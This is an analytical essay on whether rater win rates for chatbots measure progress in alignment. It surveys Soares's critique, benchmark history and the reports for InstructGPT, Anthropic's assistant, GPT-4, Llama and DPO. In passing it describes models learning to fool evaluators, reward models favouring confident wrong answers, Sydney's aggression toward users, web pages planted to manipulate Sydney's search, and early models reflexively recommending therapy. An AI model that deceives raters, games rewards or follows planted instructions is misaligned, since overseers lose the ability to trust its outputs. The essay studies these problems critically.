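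Soares counts nine or more approaches that assume the problem away or try to avoid it, and about three, all with MIRI's support, that attack part of it. He doubts Wentworth's theory that minds tend to form similar concepts, but says it would solve a big part of the problem if it were right. He supports work on understanding the internals of AI systems but thinks researchers have set their targets too low. He calls the danger "death by problem not assailed". The count depends heavily on his own judgement. He says it is no coincidence that he favours MIRI's researchers, because MIRI funds or offers to fund most of the people whose work he thinks relevant. He also warns that most of his dialogues use imaginary versions of researchers, which may misrepresent the real ones.

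Soares doesn't assess win rates either. The closest he comes is criticizing people who study "some local phenomenon of modern systems" and call it alignment, which he says lets them believe that alignment is easy. His colleague Rob Bensinger makes a similar complaint about calling image classifiers "aligned". He says that making a classifier cautious differs from making advanced AI safe in the way that building a safe bridge differs from building a safe elevator, and he worries that success with classifiers will give a false sense of progress on advanced AI. Someone who accepts this would say that InstructGPT's win rates measured success at a different task from making advanced AI safe.

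Soares's view is hard to test before the jump happens. Some people told him they could change their minds if language models proved strangely bad at ethical questions, which they expected to happen if he was right. He answered that his model predicts no such warning. Rising win rates are therefore not evidence for or against his view. By Lakatos's standard this is a weakness, because a theory with few checkable predictions has few chances to succeed, though it could still be true.

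Soares does not try to prove that the jump will come either. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he says he is summarising his claim "instead of arguing for it". So Wentworth's main assumption rests partly on an essay whose own main assumption is also disputed. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities do, and suggests that the two sides differ partly in how much autonomy or supervision they imagine the system having. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. If the disagreement does depend on supervision, win rates are evidence mainly about the supervised case, because raters judge answers that people asked for and can read.

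Some of the researchers Soares criticises replied. A co-author of the truthfulness proposal agreed that more people should aim at the central problems, but said the proposal was never meant to solve the hard part. He found that part "slippery" and feared that tackling it directly would lead to work he later considered irrelevant. He preferred to build up related knowledge and return to the central question occasionally. Rebecca Gorman, who works on how AI systems extend human values to new situations, argued that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, so researchers have to scale the problem down to a version they can study now. Her colleague Stuart Armstrong said that after many years they had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that practical experiments were now producing theoretical insights.

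These replies support Christiano's view that researchers learn to solve hard problems by first solving basic ones, but they show less about any particular easy problem. Soares could accept that experiments teach something and still ask for a case in which a method developed on an easy problem helped with the hard one. He said that Armstrong's main technique, which has a classifier ask people about ambiguous images, was worth using but revealed little about how to control a highly capable system.

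### How raters could select for looking good

Someone who doubts that any sharp left turn is coming can still worry about raters. The defenders themselves supply much of the argument, since Leike expects models to learn to fool the people who evaluate them. It has four premises:

1. Raters choose the answer that looks better to them, given their time, knowledge and tools.
2. Developers can make an answer look better without making it better.
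3. Researchers keep and copy the methods that raise win rates and drop the ones that don't.
4. At the level of optimisation that developers actually use, many methods that raise win rates do little for the quality of answers, or make it worse.

If all four are true, researchers will collect methods for making answers look good and mistake some of them for progress in alignment, even if nobody intends to.

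The first two premises are hard to deny, and the padded lists that misled some of Zheng and colleagues' model judges illustrate both. The claim about what researchers keep and copy fits much of the work on preference training, but it fits less well when a laboratory uses a range of measures, as Leike recommended. The claim about the level of optimisation is the one that needs evidence, because the other premises could all be true while answers kept getting better.

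A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose researchers try 100 training methods, each of which changes the quality of a model's answers and their surface appeal by random amounts. Raters can't tell the two apart and respond to the sum, and the researchers keep the method with the highest rating. If the changes follow normal distributions, and quality has a standard deviation of one unit, the expected gain in quality is

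$$2.5 \times \frac{1 + \rho s}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 + 2\rho s}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of appeal, $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and appeal, and 2.5 is roughly the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Spread of appeal ($s$) | Correlation ($\rho$) | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
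| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 7.1 |

When quality and appeal vary equally and independently, selection by raters produces about 70% of the improvement in quality that selection by perfect judges would. If appeal instead varies three times as much, most of the gain is in appeal, but quality still rises. Quality falls only when $\rho s$ is below −1, which requires that appeal vary more than quality and that methods which raise one tend to lower the other. The critics therefore need to show more than that raters are imperfect.

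The level of optimisation matters because these quantities can change as a field matures. Early models differ greatly in quality, as LLaMA and Vicuna did, and almost any rater can see which is better. Once every candidate is fluent and mostly helpful, raters will notice fewer differences in quality, so appeal will account for more of the difference between candidates. A field could therefore move from the table's second row toward the last while its win rates kept rising.

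In his reply to Soares, Armstrong describes an experiment with the same structure. His team trained an image classifier on faces with words written on them, and in the training images the word always matched the expression. A classifier that uses the word does as well on these images as one that uses the expression. The two differ only when the word and expression conflict, as when a smiling face has "SAD" written on it. Ordinary chat may resemble the training images in that good answers usually look good. If so, thousands of votes will not show whether a model has learned to give good answers or answers that merely look good.

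Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the more general complaint in *Position*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They list RLHF scores among the measures that researchers optimise before checking that those measures track the underlying goal. They think the check is harder in alignment than elsewhere in AI because people have to work out through deliberation what counts as aligned, and they have not agreed, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is looking. If a field adopts a benchmark before there is agreement, they argue, it will move quickly toward whichever definition happened to catch on first.

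A defender of win rates could argue that if human judgement partly determines what alignment is, asking people seems a sensible place to begin. But a rater who picks one of two answers hears few reasons and does little reconsidering, unlike people who deliberate.

The defenders' main reply is that developers can help raters see more. Examples include Leike's bug-finding assistant and the reference solutions that helped GPT-4 mark mathematics. In the calculation, such help reduces the effect of appeal on the rating.

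The strength of this reply depends on how developers train the assistant. If they reward it for criticisms that raters find convincing, the same selection argument applies to the criticisms. If they reward it for finding flaws that researchers planted, they have a check that does not depend on what raters like, at least for the kinds of flaws people know how to plant. Soares's dilemma about the second system also applies, because an assistant that can follow a very capable model may be hard to trust for the same reasons as the model.

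### How benchmarking changed AI research

Koch and Peterson offer historical evidence on what happens when a field adopts a single score. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, consulted archives, and analysed about 90,000 papers. They divide the history into three periods, whose boundary years vary slightly within the paper.

From the mid-1950s to 1987, most leading AI researchers tried to build intelligence out of symbols and rules, but they agreed on little else. John McCarthy believed in formal logic and Marvin Minsky in the interaction of many simple modules, and they ended up running separate schools. DARPA gave large grants to a few eminent people and asked for little in return. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, DARPA's managers judged the work partly from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.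 Researchers had no accepted way to settle their disputes. They drew attention to their work with toy problems and large promises, and when the promises failed in the late 1980s, much of the funding disappeared.

The benchmarking period lasted from 1987 to 2011. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, but every team had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. The score was crude, since it ignored meaning and weighted all words equally, but it settled a question that people had argued about for years.

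Koch and Peterson call the third period, from 2012 to 2021, a monoculture. To measure it, they searched papers published from 1993 to 2018 at 14 leading venues for terms linked to five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each. Publication on neural networks began growing rapidly in 2013, just after a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The rate for the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing quickly, Koch and Peterson treat a level rate as a decline in relevance.

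This evidence shows that one approach came to dominate, but not that benchmarking alone was responsible. Researchers used benchmarks for about 25 years while decision trees, Bayesian models, support vector machines and neural networks all remained competitive. Koch and Peterson explain that other standards still mattered then. The editor of the field's first journal asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Many papers also included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it. The field narrowed when neural networks pulled ahead with the help of graphics processors and very large datasets, and when companies with the money to exploit this replaced government as the main sponsors. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, calls the result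 a symbiosis. Large neural networks scored best on benchmarks, and their opacity made it harder for researchers to judge them in any other way.

If the same holds for alignment, a win rate should narrow research only where other standards are weak and one method keeps improving with more resources. Leike's complaint that alignment researchers could not agree on what counted as progress suggests other standards were weak. It is less clear that RLHF gave rich laboratories the same advantage. The comparisons behind InstructGPT were affordable, but few outsiders had a similar model to build on.

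Defenders can also use this history. They can point out that three decades of free exploration left AI researchers divided, while two contests settled a major dispute. Koch and Peterson themselves suggest that the best argument for the monoculture is that it has brought the field closer to its original dream of general AI. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution.

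Critics can reply that the monoculture had drawbacks. Koch and Peterson think researchers gave up other qualities for accuracy, including explainability, which anyone trying to align a powerful system would want. They consider it "unanswerable" whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

Lotfi and colleagues reply to the defenders that benchmarks once led most of the field away from the approach that later succeeded. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. Neural networks could win in 2012 only because a few people had kept working on them. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that researchers abandoned for good, so nobody can measure the total harm. They also argue that success on questions with a definite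 answer is no evidence about alignment. This objection applies to the speech contests, where the organisers could compare each transcript with the words actually spoken.

### Benchmarks as a way to end arguments

Koch and Peterson classify small leaderboard gains as what Kuhn called normal science. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, a commentary in *Digital Society*, prefers the phrase "normalizing research". He observes that conflict had long been the norm in AI. Researchers had to create an orderly sequence of small improvements by agreeing on a benchmark and setting aside their theoretical disputes.

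Campolo traces the practice to distrust. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, accused speech recognition researchers of relying on glamour and deceit. The field later turned to simple measurements that a sceptical funder could check. Campolo compares this with the American army engineers who took up cost-benefit analysis when politicians challenged their expertise. In both cases, outside pressure influenced the choice of a numerical measure more than scientific need did.

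Measurement began as a way to discipline researchers, then came to motivate them. The linguist Mark Liberman recalled that researchers who had resented being graded were soon testing their own systems as often as they could, and he compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game. Leike recommends much the same cycle. Defenders can fairly say that quick feedback keeps people working and lets them find their mistakes early.

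Campolo also proposes that this culture focuses researchers on the present. They aim to beat the current best result, and when scores approach the maximum, they usually build a harder test and start again. They can repeat this indefinitely without asking how far they are from the goal the first test stood for.

Campolo offers these ideas as hypotheses about machine learning in general, not about preference metrics. Still, he gives a reason to be cautious about one of the defenders' strongest points, that people who disagree about alignment can agree on which model won more comparisons. He notes that evaluation results alone can't explain why a community chose a benchmark. Alignment researchers may have settled on win rates partly because, with a number to compare, they could stop arguing about what alignment requires. If so, their agreement is poor evidence that win rates measure alignment.

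## How each side read the progress reports of 2022 to 2024

Defenders and critics of win rates often drew on the same documents. When AI developers announced new chat models from 2022 to 2024, they reported how often raters preferred the models' answers. Critics seldom disputed these numbers, but they disagreed with defenders about what the numbers measured. Few of the people quoted so far commented on individual reports, so some readings below are reconstructed from their general arguments. These are worded as what a defender or critic "could" say.

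### InstructGPT, March 2022

In OpenAI's best-known InstructGPT result, labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two models share an architecture, and OpenAI attributes the result to training on human data. The prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, and the labellers came from a team of about 40 contractors. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which is the same size as GPT-3, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, give or take three points.

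Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, reads this as equivalent to making the model more than a hundred times larger. He calls it "absolutely wild" and says that even a fivefold increase would have amazed him. In his view, it revealed an "alignment overhang", meaning that a moderate amount of training could make large models behave much more as people wanted. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, which supports his view.

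This comparison put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though. It had learned to continue web pages, so it might answer an instruction with more instructions. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. Two of the researchers therefore spent an hour each looking for an introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the better text, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. On the Elo scale its lead shrank from about 300 points to about 156, so a good prompt closed roughly half the gap without any training. Labellers still preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this help, so Leike's comparison still holds. But part of the 85% reflects whether a model treats its input as an instruction.

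In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers write that their method aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to human values more broadly. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a chat room. Most of the customers who supplied the prompts came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Even customers' wishes may be a poor guide. OpenAI gives the example of a company that wants people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

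*Structured Like a Language Model*, a critical essay from December 2022, describes how OpenAI prepared the labellers with an onboarding process and detailed instructions. It comments that, like the model, "human labour also needs reinforcing". A critic could add that people following OpenAI's instructions both supplied the model's training data and judged its output. In one test, however, OpenAI hired a second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, but it doesn't rule out tastes that both groups shared.

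At least one of InstructGPT's habits, hedging, probably did come from the instructions given to labellers. OpenAI had told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a researcher asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

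OpenAI also measured more than preference, and much of what it measured improved. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. A defender could fairly cite this as evidence that labellers were rewarding more than an appealing style. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model behind the headline result did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. On prompts designed to elicit offensive text, the least toxic model was a version of GPT-3 that had only imitated labellers' demonstrations, and labellers liked it least. OpenAI thinks this model may have written very short or broken answers, in which case the labellers had good reason to dislike it.

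The researchers also acknowledged that, by working on current models, they were "not directly facing alignment problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems". Soares could accept every number in the paper and reply that those are the problems he cares about.

### Anthropic's assistant, April 2022

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported similar work at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn, and the team converted the resulting win rates into Elo ratings. The paper's main chart plots these ratings for models of different sizes. Crowdworkers preferred models trained with RLHF to models that behaved like a raw model with a good prompt, and they liked the RLHF models even better when the team retrained them roughly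 every week on fresh comparisons.

Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful and harmless far more effectively than increasing their size did. They also used the ratings in the way Leike recommends. To find out whether the weekly retraining helped, or whether the newer models had simply seen more data, they trained two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only answers from the earliest model, while the other also included answers from later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed set. A defender could cite this as a question about method that researchers answered with a preference metric.

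The chart has separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two often conflict. When the team trained a reward model mainly on one kind of judgement, it did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. At an earlier stage, many models had the opposite problem and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The "preference" that models were trained to maximise therefore depended on which question the team asked raters and how it mixed the answers.

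The most quotable number came from Anthropic, which hired professional writers to compose good conversations and found that crowdworkers preferred its model's replies to theirs about 57% of the time (56% in another passage). Bai and colleagues advised caution because they thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and could think of harder ones on which people would probably win. Their purely helpful model beat the writers only 51% of the time, which did not fit its other ratings. They expected their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant in practice.

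They also had doubts about the judges. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the early data. The team let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, and found that their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which it considered poor. The crowdworkers were told to reward honest answers, but they often preferred answers with broken web links, even though checking a link takes only a few seconds.

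Other errors were harder to catch. When a writer asked where the word "gaol" comes from, the model gave a fluent answer with mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. The team concluded more generally that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately". Although the team thought RLHF was working, this conclusion is close to the critics' argument about raters.

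The reward model made the same kind of mistake. In one test it had to choose between an assistant that admitted it couldn't explain American presidential elections and one that explained them confidently but got the number of electors wrong. It strongly preferred the second. Over the whole test it chose correctly 86% of the time, against an average of 75% that another group had reported for people. That result will impress someone who wants a generally good judge, but someone who worries about deception will notice that the model's three most confident mistakes all favoured a misleading answer, as in the elections example.

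Bai and colleagues acknowledged this problem and did not claim to have solved it. They said they had not focused on honesty, because they expected other techniques to work better for it than human feedback alone. But they wrote that "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", and cited evidence that larger models are more capable. Soares could object that a system may become very good at behaving well under supervision without acquiring goals that would keep it well behaved elsewhere. The Elo ratings can't show whether a system has such goals, because crowdworkers see only its behaviour.

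### What made ChatGPT succeed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people argued more about the size of its audience than about win rates. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction to the training method, describes ChatGPT as the method's "most recent success".

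Some people who worried about AI risk agreed, and thought this was bad news. If RLHF had made ChatGPT succeed, alignment researchers had helped start a commercial race. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) disputed the premise, writing that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. One reader found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. As far as the reader could tell, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and ChatGPT's effect was comparable to about $10 billion of investment in AI.

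Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas the earlier models were meant for software developers, and ChatGPT was much easier to try. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, so they saw several years of progress at once when they used it. He thought OpenAI could have had much the same success by training the model to imitate good conversations.

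His closest evidence came from two models that OpenAI had offered to developers. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Direct comparisons that Christiano had seen suggested that text-davinci-003 had a real but modest advantage. The advantage of RLHF looks larger in the InstructGPT results, where labellers preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time to one that had only imitated human demonstrations. But the apparent benefit of RLHF depends on the model it is compared with, and text-davinci-002 was probably a stronger baseline because it had learned from the best of the models' own answers.

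The reader soon found new evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was notorious for its aggression toward users. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and the reader thought the result was not a viable product. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Another commenter pointed out that users had deliberately planted web pages for Sydney's search function to find. Ordinary test questions, including the prompts used to measure win rates, would reveal little about how a chatbot handles that sort of attack. Raters could therefore like two models about equally even if a hostile user could embarrass one model's maker much more easily.

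Nobody in the exchange had a comparison of the same base model on the same free website with and without RLHF, which would have settled the question. Without that, ChatGPT's popularity is weak evidence about RLHF in either direction. The two sides also reversed their usual positions. Christiano, who had worked on RLHF for years, played down its effect, while the reader who thought RLHF had done harm argued that its effect was large.

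Christiano and the reader settled the argument about the $10 billion. The reader compared it with total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about what that increase meant. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the reader thought it was more like eight to sixteen.

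### GPT-4, MT-Bench and Llama 2, March to July 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a single win rate in its main discussion of results. Labellers preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or to OpenAI's service for developers. They saw the two answers in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and were told to judge whether an answer was what the user would have wanted. The sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points either way.

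OpenAI presents the result as a substantial improvement in the ability to follow users' intent. A defender could say that this is what alignment means in ordinary use, and that the test was large and blind. But the figure appears in the chapter on capabilities, between exam scores and image inputs. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in its original training as well as in anything OpenAI did afterwards, and OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4. A critic could therefore say the 70.2% figure shows that OpenAI had built a better model, but not that the company had become better at alignment.

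OpenAI removed any prompt with sensitive or disallowed content, including sexual content and hate speech. This may have been kinder to the labellers, but it means the win rate contains little information about how either model responds to dangerous requests.

One result in the report does isolate the effect of RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam skills came mainly from its earlier training on text. A defender could take this to show that exams miss whatever RLHF improves. A critic could answer that RLHF had changed the model's manner rather than its knowledge, as one would expect if RLHF mainly taught the model to please.

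*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) objects that the report's exam scores are hard to replicate because the data are unavailable. Its researchers tested GPT-4 on their own university exam instead. GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, about the same as the average student and 3.5 points more than GPT-3.5, although the marker knew which answers came from GPT-4. The objection did not cover the report's 70.2% win rate, which was harder for outsiders to check, since anyone with an exam can give it to GPT-4 but few outsiders had thousands of real users' prompts.

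Three months later Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench. They attributed the mismatch between users' preferences and exam scores to a fault in the exams, and recommended measuring preference as well. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. They conceded that they had focused on helpfulness, largely neglected safety, and combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single score.

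Their case against relying on exams is convincing, because an exam that doesn't distinguish Vicuna's answer about bond purchases from LLaMA's misses something important. But a critic could point out that this example concerns usefulness and doesn't show that preferences would also reveal whether a model is honest when a lie would please the user. GPT-4's agreement with people doesn't show this either, since people may miss the same lies.

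In July 2023 Meta published *Llama 2*, a paper describing a family of models that anyone could download. Human raters preferred the largest chat model, with 70 billion parameters, to ChatGPT in 36% of comparisons. Like any win rate, this figure is hard to interpret without the share of draws. A defender could say that an open model had come close enough to the market leader to be worth comparing with it, and that the comparison gave other developers a target.

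The researchers then removed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and Llama 2's overall win rate rose to 44%. On prompts with a single turn, it rose from 36% to nearly 49%. Llama 2 had not changed, but a reader who saw only the two overall figures might have attributed the eight-point difference to a new and better version.

The researchers also examined Llama 2's good results on factual questions. In some cases both models had answered correctly, and raters had chosen Llama 2 for its style. The researchers warn that these results do not indicate how often either model makes things up. Their warning matches the critics' fear that a model could win on factual questions because of its style. But the researchers do not report how common such cases were, so we can't conclude that most of the wins were like this.

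*Llama 2* also reports no trend in win rate with word count. The researchers counted the words in the prompt and the answers together, so the flat trend means that Llama 2 did about as well in long exchanges as in short ones. It doesn't settle the worry that raters reward length, because it doesn't show whether they preferred the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

### Smaller teams and Llama 3

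With models as judges, smaller teams could make the same sort of announcement without hiring raters. In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face presented Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, and reported its win rate on AlpacaEval. The team had trained Zephyr on preferences supplied by GPT-4, which was also the judge on AlpacaEval. A defender could describe this as an inexpensive method that any laboratory could copy and test, while a critic could reply that the win rate measured how well a small model had learned GPT-4's preferences.

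*Safe RLHF* (2023), from the same month, lets us compare model and human judges on one project. The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, and used both to improve Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds. GPT-4 and human raters then compared the results. The table shows the final model's gains over Alpaca-7B and the win rate each implies.

| Quality | Judge | Gain in Elo points | Implied win rate |
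|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |

Both GPT-4 and the human judges found a large improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness, which is good evidence that the training did something people could notice. GPT-4's judgments showed a slightly larger gain in harmlessness than in helpfulness, while the human judgments showed a much larger gain in helpfulness. If a team had used only one judge, its conclusion about which quality improved more would have depended on which judge it chose.

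Meta had tightened its procedure by the time of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It kept the prompts for human evaluation from the teams that built the models, so that they could not tune a model to the test, and it reported a separate win rate for each kind of task. On nearly all of these tasks, the difference between the largest Llama 3 model and GPT-4 was within the margin of error. A defender could see the tighter procedure as a sign that the field was learning from its mistakes. A critic could answer that developers who never see the prompts can still tune a model to what raters generally like.

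Meta's researchers also found that their human evaluations were consistent with the standard benchmarks. A year earlier, Zheng and colleagues had argued for measuring preference because it differed from those benchmarks. Both findings can hold because Zheng and colleagues compared a raw model with its chat version, while Meta compared finished chat models. But if human raters and benchmarks rank finished chat models the same way, win rates between those models may largely reflect general ability.

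### What the numbers measured

In the table below, a dagger marks a reading reconstructed from general arguments. The other readings come from what people wrote about the result.

| Report | Number | Read as progress in alignment | Read as something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Small model preferred to GPT-3; 85% at equal size | Worth a hundredfold increase in size (Leike) | The preferences of one specific group (OpenAI) |
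| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 56–57% over professional writers | Human feedback helps far more than size (Bai and colleagues) | Partly easy questions and errors that raters miss (Bai and colleagues) |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 100 million monthly users | RLHF's latest success (Hugging Face) | Easy access to models that had already improved (Christiano) |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 70.2% over GPT-3.5 | Better at following users' intent (OpenAI) | A more capable model† |
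| MT-Bench, 2023 | Over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people | Preferences show what exams miss (Zheng and colleagues) | They show usefulness, not honesty† |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 36% or 44% over ChatGPT | An open model close to the leader† | Partly style and the opponent's prompt (*Llama 2*) |
| Zephyr, 2023 | AlpacaEval win rate | A cheap recipe that others can test† | Similarity to GPT-4's tastes† |

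Several of the sceptical readings come from the developers themselves. Critics could make their case by citing what the developers had written, and defenders could truthfully say that the limitations were already in print. The two sides gave different weight to the same published facts.

Some of the reports, however, are more open to both readings than others. When two models start from the same raw model, as the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 did, a difference in win rate must come from the later training. When GPT-4 is compared with GPT-3.5, or Llama 2 with ChatGPT, the win rate also reflects everything else that differs between the models. InstructGPT's 85% is therefore much better evidence about alignment training than GPT-4's 70.2%, although newspapers and investors had more reason to care about the GPT-4 result.

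Even the cleaner comparisons do not settle what the training improved. Training lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard benchmarks. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some of the original training text back in, but the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two tests of reading comprehension. Anthropic's larger models did better on almost every benchmark after RLHF, and Vicuna's scores were about the same as LLaMA's. Raters preferred the trained model in all three cases, so they were clearly responding to something that the benchmarks did not measure. A defender could call it alignment, because it appeared when developers trained models on what people wanted. A critic could agree that it was real but ask for a test of honesty or safety that did not depend on raters' preferences before calling it alignment.

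## Whether published results can be compared and added up

RLHF was hard to copy because a team needed a reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a steady supply of new answers from the model in training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), took a lot of compute and was often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed how to do without most of this. Its method, DPO, is the clearest case in preference training of other groups building on one group's result.

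### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF trains a model to earn high rewards without straying far from the starting model. In theory, this problem has an exact solution: the starting model's probability of giving each answer is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues used this relation in reverse. If the trained model is the ideal one, an answer's reward must equal $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the trained model's probability of giving the answer divided by the starting model's. The extra term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so a team can skip the reward model and train directly on stored comparisons by minimising

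$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The two models are identical at the start, so the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training makes the model twice as likely to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one. The predicted chance for the preferred answer then rises to 80%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

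Researchers soon produced many variants of this formula. SimPO leaves out the starting model, and KTO needs only answers marked good or bad, not pairs. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) treat KTO and two other methods as one mathematical family, which they extend from pairs to ranked lists. Without such an extension, a team that had ranked five answers would have to split the ranking into ten pairs.

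Testing a variant is also cheap. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) puts the cost of judging one model at about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard. The low cost let Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, compare a new method with twelve existing ones on two base models, using a single machine's worth of graphics processors.

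### Whether the rankings held

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and short dialogues. Methods like DPO then led many academic benchmarks, although the best-known commercial chatbots relied on reward models and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that academics had been running PPO badly. They found that PPO worked better when they normalised the learning signal, used large batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the model in training. With these changes, PPO beat DPO and the other methods on every task they tried, from dialogue to programming. On a set of programming contest problems, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4%, against 16.4% for an earlier specialised system with 41 billion parameters.

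The programming result is especially useful because programs are scored by whether they pass their tests, so the result does not depend on a rater's taste. It also shows how a published ranking can go wrong. The earlier comparisons had measured DPO against a poorly tuned rival method, and readers could not see this from the win rates.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) varied each component of preference training separately. Like Xu and colleagues, they found that PPO outperformed DPO, but by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data mattered more, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Larger reward models improved performance by up to 5% in mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere.

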